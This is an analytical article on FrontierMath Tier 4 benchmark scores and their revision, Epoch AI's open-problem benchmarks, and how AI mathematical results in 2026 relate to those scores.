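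The table below compares three possible outcomes for GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents. It is based on the assumptions that all 12 corrected problems were private and that each model would solve the same sound problems again.

| | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | AI co-mathematician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 score | 31% | 35% | 48% |
| Version 2, if it solves no corrected problems | 37% | 41% | 56% |
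| Version 2, if it solves them at the same rate as sound ones | 52% | 59% | 79% |
| Version 2, if it solves all of them | 66% | 71% | 85% |
| Reported version 2 score | none | 72.5% | 75.6% |

The co-mathematician's new score is close to what you would expect from its old one. GPT-5.5's new score is five or six problems higher than expected from its old one. A luckier run or a change in the test conditions could account for some of that difference.

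The corrected problems may also have been easier for AI models than the average Tier 4 problem. An AI-assisted review is most likely to expose a wrong stored answer when the AI can solve the problem. If the reviewers relied on GPT-5.5, as abvx suggests, the corrected problems would tend to be ones it could solve. The co-mathematician gained only eight problems from the corrections and had solved a higher share of the sound ones, which is some evidence against a large effect. A fault in a problem that no model can solve would be much harder to find this way, so some of the problems still unsolved in version 2 may also be faulty.

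Neither Epoch AI's newsletter nor Digital Applied's table gives a version 2 score for GPT-5.2 Pro. If Epoch AI kept the January answers, it could regrade them on problems where only the stored answer or the checker has changed. It would have to run the model again on problems with a new statement. Until then, about 50 percent is a reasonable estimate of GPT-5.2 Pro's version 2 score, but anything from 37 to 66 percent is possible even if all 15 of its correct answers still count.

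### Rankings and gaps

Epoch AI reports that model rankings on version 2 are similar to those on version 1. Digital Applied finds this reassuring because a flawed test can still rank models correctly if its errors affect all of them proportionally.

Problems that no model could get credit for add nothing to any score, so they can't put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. They also have no effect on McNemar's test, so the statistical evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro was better than Gemini 3 Pro in January is about the same as it was before the review. Counting only 29 sound problems would raise their scores to 52 and 31 percent and widen the gap from 12.5 points to 21.

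Corrected problems can change the gap between models, because models can now earn points on them and some will earn more than others. The January repairs widened the leader's advantage, but in June another leader's advantage shrank. The co-mathematician was six problems ahead of GPT-5.5 (xhigh) on version 1 and only one or two ahead on version 2. Gemini 3 Pro could in principle have made up its six-problem deficit on the 12 corrected problems, but only by solving at least six more of them than GPT-5.2 Pro.

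## Did rising Tier 4 scores go together with new mathematics?

Tier 4 scores and AI results on unsolved problems both rose steeply in 2026, and the biggest results came after most of the rise in scores. When GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31 percent in January, AI models had answered only a few open questions, most of them minor. An OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in May, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem in September, and proofs of major theorems began to appear in October.

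A model's Tier 4 score was still a poor guide to whether it would solve an open problem. A model that had scored 19 percent could solve one in March, but models that had scored between 83 and 88 percent solved none of 68 open problems in September.

### From 6 percent to 97.6 percent

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025. The best score that day was o4-mini's 6.25 percent, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the forecasting site Manifold. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), gives the best score as about 5 percent. It adds that all models together had solved three problems by then, using assumptions that were correct but not properly justified.

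| Date | Model or system | Version | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (high) | 1 | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 9 of 48 | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 1 | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| June 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 2 | 31 of 41 | 76% |
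| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

Scores on the two versions can't be compared directly, because version 2 corrected or removed the faulty problems. The version 2 counts are worked out from the percentages. QbitAI reports that the reviewers used Claude Opus 4.7 as well as GPT-5.5 to flag suspect problems, which mathematicians then checked.

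The last two scores are from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model. OpenAI ran its own models and reported the best result at any reasoning effort, which is slightly more generous than reporting a single run at one setting. The page's table lists GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, at 83.0 percent. QbitAI lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 90.2 percent, which is one more solved problem than in OpenAI's table.

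The number of problems solved by at least one model also rose. Epoch AI counted nine in October 2025, and the total was 17 after the January record and 20 in March. In May, *AI co-mathematician* reported that its system had solved three problems no earlier system had solved, and had failed on two that an earlier system had solved. The total must therefore have been 25 by then, when only about 30 of the 48 problems were sound.

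By 12 September only one problem in version 2 was left, and GPT-6 Astra solved it. Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone wrote the problem. In January he had noticed unintended numerical shortcuts in the solutions to two of his other problems. QbitAI reports that he found GPT-6 Astra's approach quite close to his own. He also said he now found it hard to be surprised.

OpenAI's access to some of the problems cannot explain a score this high. Even if all seven removed problems were among the 20 held-out ones, 13 held-out problems remain in version 2. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved at least 12 held-out problems.

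Tier 4 is so close to saturated that even a perfect score would not be significantly better than Fable 5's. If a model solved all 41 problems, including the five that Fable 5 missed in OpenAI's table, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. Astra's lead of four problems gives a p-value of 0.125 at best.

### What people had expected

Short-term forecasts did well. In a small Manifold market on the best Tier 4 score at the end of 2025, traders gave a 50 percent chance to a score between 10 and 20 percent, a 28 percent chance to one between 20 and 30, and a 5 percent chance to one between 30 and 40. The best score at the end of the year was Gemini 3 Pro's 19 percent, which was in the range traders had considered most likely.

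The outcome depended on lucky timing. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, but Epoch AI didn't test it until January. If Epoch AI had run the same test three weeks earlier, the outcome that traders gave a 5 percent chance would have happened.

Longer-term forecasts were much too cautious. According to QbitAI, Terence Tao thought in 2024 that AI might be unable to solve the hardest of the original problems, those in Tier 3, for several years. The best model scored 87 percent on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 in June 2026, 19 months after the benchmark's launch. Epoch AI had written that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, but models solved every one that remained after the review in 14 months.

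Another prediction proved more accurate. A few days after the January record, Epoch AI wrote that AI systems would probably soon solve problems no human had solved.

### What GPT-5.2 Pro had contributed by January

GPT-5.2 Pro had already produced at least one new theorem when Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI described the work on the day it released the model. The work addressed whether a statistical estimate always improves, on average, with more data. Viering, Mey and Loog had posed this question at a conference on learning theory in 2019, and researchers then found simple settings in which extra data increased the average error. Nobody had settled one of the most basic cases, a bell curve with a known centre and unknown width.

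The researchers asked GPT-5.2 Pro to solve this case and gave it no strategy or outline. It proved that more data always helps here. When they asked how general the result was, it extended the result to higher dimensions and to other common statistical models. The researchers and outside experts checked the proof.

The basic case turns out to be short. The following is an original calculation, with the error measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability curve approximates another. With n observations, the average error of the usual estimate is

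½ [2/(n−2) + ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2)],

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For three, four, five and six observations this gives 0.82, 0.36, 0.23 and 0.16. To see that it keeps falling, write x = n/2. The slope of the expression in brackets is ψ′(x) − 1/x − 1/(x−1)². A standard inequality, ψ′(x) < 1/x + 1/x², makes the slope smaller than 1/x² − 1/(x−1)², which is negative.

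An open problem is not necessarily harder than a test problem, since it may just have had less attention. A question can stay open for years and still have an answer that fits in a paragraph, while a Tier 4 problem with a known answer may take an expert weeks.

The same is true of many problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand of them. By late January, AI systems had solved several that were previously open. GPT-5.2 Pro solved one of these, problem 728, that month together with Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, was not impressed by most of the early successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and that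 the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

In his August essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), Tao objects that most of the evidence on AI's mathematical abilities does not come from controlled conditions. He writes that companies and users announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. OpenAI's account of the learning-curve proof is fairly open about the human help, but it omits the number of attempts and the number of other open problems on which the model failed.

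Tao points to First Proof, which requires written proofs, as better evidence. In its second round, the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. The referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. However, the contributors had already solved these problems, so First Proof doesn't test whether AI systems can solve open ones.

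### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems on 27 January 2026, four days after it published the corrected January scores. The test began with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A program can check a proposed solution to each problem.

One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the pattern of symmetries known as the Mathieu group M₂₃. Checking a given polynomial is quick, but no known method could find one, including large computer searches. Other problems ask for a procedure that works for every whole number, and the program tests it on large numbers for which nobody has an example. Passing is strong evidence that the procedure always works, but not a proof.

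The contributors guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving each problem. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, so the easiest open problems overlap with Tier 4 in estimated working time. Each problem also has an importance rating. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four levels, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", which means a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

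Epoch AI staff tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the problems through the companies' websites. The models could generally solve "warm-up" versions with known solutions, which shows that they understood the subject and the instructions. They showed little promise on the open versions. Sometimes they kept trying to optimise when the problem probably needed a new idea, and sometimes they recognised that the problem was open and gave up. The staff used simple prompts and made few attempts, and Epoch AI expected that much longer runs would help.

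GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent on Tier 4 at its launch in March but did no better on the open problems, solving none. It made some new observations on one of them, but the problem's author had anticipated observations of that kind and considered them relatively uninteresting.

That count rose above zero before the end of the month, when two outside users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro to prove a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had since failed several times to prove. Brian had rated the problem moderately interesting and planned to publish the solution. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 (xhigh), Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could then also solve it at least some of the time on Epoch AI's own software.

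Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve this open problem with the right setup, although it scored only 19 percent on Tier 4. That was far below the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, which had made no headway on the set in January. The case also shows that a failed first attempt proves little. In July Epoch AI removed the problem from the set because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough.

The set then grew to 50 problems, and solutions to more important ones began to appear in August. A team that included human mathematicians found the M₂₃ polynomial, a result Epoch AI had rated a major advance. An Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, crediting three people and Claude. This is a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions.

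Epoch AI had difficulty deciding whether to credit humans or AI. It first marked the polynomial as solved by humans, because one member of the team said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. It provisionally marked the matrix as solved by AI. In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but AI did not solve on its own.

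Open Problems cannot produce a series of scores like the one for Tier 4. Epoch AI retires a problem once somebody solves it, since later models could look up the answer, and it doesn't publish percentage scores for individual models. It also estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems have no solution that the programs could check.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, gives each model a score. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

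A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in the formal language Lean. The test therefore needs no stored answers, and a solver can't earn credit by extrapolating a pattern. The model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

| Model | Tier 4, version 2 | FrontierMath Erdős |
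|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3% (2 of 68) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 also solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The test used a pre-release version of Astra. A tight budget alone does not explain Astra's failures, because Epoch AI tracked its spending with the wrong prices and each failed attempt cost between $545 and $572, nearly twice the intended limit.

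Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems. It solved two of them on every attempt (six of six and four of four). It failed all 172 attempts on 56 of the others. The whole effort cost more than $220,000.

The oldest of the five dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 8/16 for the first example, 7/16 for the second, and about 0.22 for the best earlier construction. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as you like, although its proof doesn't indicate how large the sets must be.

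Another solution settled the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n points and more than (k−2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, if n is at least k. For k = 3, this is true because two of the more than n/2 links must share a point, and those two links form the only tree with three points.

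Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's proof surprisingly short and elegant. It runs as follows.

1. Take a graph with n points and m links, and list all n! orderings of its points. For each ordering, count the links at the point that comes first.
2. Each point comes first in (n−1)! orderings, and each link has two ends, so the counts add up to 2m(n−1)!.
3. Suppose the graph does not contain some tree with k points. An argument by induction, which is the main part of the proof, then shows that the total is at most (k−2)n!.
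4. Dividing both totals by (n−1)! gives 2m ≤ (k−2)n. A graph with more links than this must therefore contain the tree.

Requiring proofs in Lean lowers the scores. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite.

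By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The count includes problems solved by anyone, with any budget, so it is not comparable with Astra's 3 percent. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 manuscripts, which settled many of the problems at once.

### The theorems of late 2026

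OpenAI published that collection on 6 October. It contained 722 papers with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) calls the event the "MathApocalypse" and argues that 2026 may be the most significant year in mathematics since Euclid.

An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, came out in November. Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, in papers dated 4 December. FrontierMath: Open Problems had already included a problem that amounts to disproving the same conjecture.

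### Did the scores rise first?

Rising Tier 4 scores did go together with important new results. The best score had risen from 6 to 48 percent by the time OpenAI announced the unit distance result on 20 May. In July Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 1 August, then two on gaps between primes when it launched Astra. One of those two shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. The October collection came less than four weeks after Tier 4 was saturated.

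OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 Pro's learning-curve proof, a minor result, six weeks before Epoch AI reported the model's 31 percent score on Tier 4.

The sequence is weak evidence of a direct connection, because new models improved at most things, and almost any two measures of AI ability would have risen together in 2026. Comparing models tested at the same time is more informative, and here the evidence is mixed. Astra led on both Tier 4 and FrontierMath Erdős. On Erdős it solved only two problems and the other four models solved none, but the difference is probably real, because Astra solved both problems in all ten of its attempts. Tier 4 could not have shown how large the difference was. Fable 5 had solved 36 of the 41 problems, so a later model could solve at most five more, however much better it was at research.

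A model can contribute new mathematics even if it scores zero on FrontierMath Erdős. Fable 5 scored zero, but Alpöge had found the Jacobian counterexample with it six weeks earlier. He chose the problem and could work with the model as he liked.

The models that proved the theorems often have no known Tier 4 score. OpenAI used unreleased models for the October collection and the December result, and these might have scored well above the best public model of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell what Tier 4 score goes with the ability to prove a given theorem.

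### Selective reporting, cost and human help

Tier 4 scores include every failure, while most reports of new theorems do not. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of 4,000 open problems. If a company tries it on all of them, the model will solve about 40. Anyone who sees only those 40 solutions will think the model is much stronger than it is. A small rise in the success rate, or a decision to try more problems, can look like a sudden large improvement in the model's ability.

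*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October collection, mostly with a single prompt. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent, and completely solved fewer. That is still a remarkable result for open problems, but it is far below 97.6 percent.

Acknowledgements in research papers provide evidence that does not depend on company announcements. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. In 6 percent, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. A greater willingness to mention AI may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. Mathematical research was changing during the same months that Tier 4 approached saturation.

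The two kinds of result also differ in cost. The Tier 4 budget of one million tokens costs $50 at Astra's output price, and the limit on FrontierMath Erdős is six times that. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution there at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3 percent success rate. Including all the extra attempts, the five solutions cost about $44,000 each. A company that spends more can find more theorems with the same model, so some of the results after May may be due to larger budgets.

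Human help could make AI look ready for research too early. One of the mathematicians who worked on the M₂₃ polynomial said they made some of the most important decisions themselves. Before any of its open problems was solved, Epoch AI published a list of factors that might weaken such a result, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards afterwards. The list included human collaboration, earlier work that the problem's author had missed, and searches on a very large computer. FrontierMath Erdős rules out human help during an attempt and fixes the budget, so its low scores are better evidence of what a public model could do alone in September, but within weeks they were out of date as a guide to what AI could do with more resources.

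### Epoch AI's case for other tests

Before Tier 4 was saturated, Epoch AI had argued that tests of this general kind were coming to an end. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (5 May 2026), Greg Burnham writes that these tests usually consist of text-only questions with answers that are easy to grade, and that human experts can solve them in several hours and do better than AI. He considers this combination obsolete and proposes dropping at least one of these features.

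The easiest option is to stop limiting tests to text. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models got about 40 percent right. Testers could also set much longer tasks, such as writing a compiler that works as well as the common ones, or accept work that is hard to grade. For work that is hard to grade, Burnham suggests using existing judges. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions, and the same could be done with law reviews or prizes for the best conference paper.

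Tier 4 already used problems that may take weeks to solve. Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős go further and drop the requirement that human experts can do the task. Solving one of their problems is therefore valuable in itself, and the tests remain useful even after models reach human level.

Tests on open problems become less useful in another way, because every published solution may end up in later models' training data. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest. With 17 of the 68 already solved by late October, that could soon leave 51 problems or fewer.
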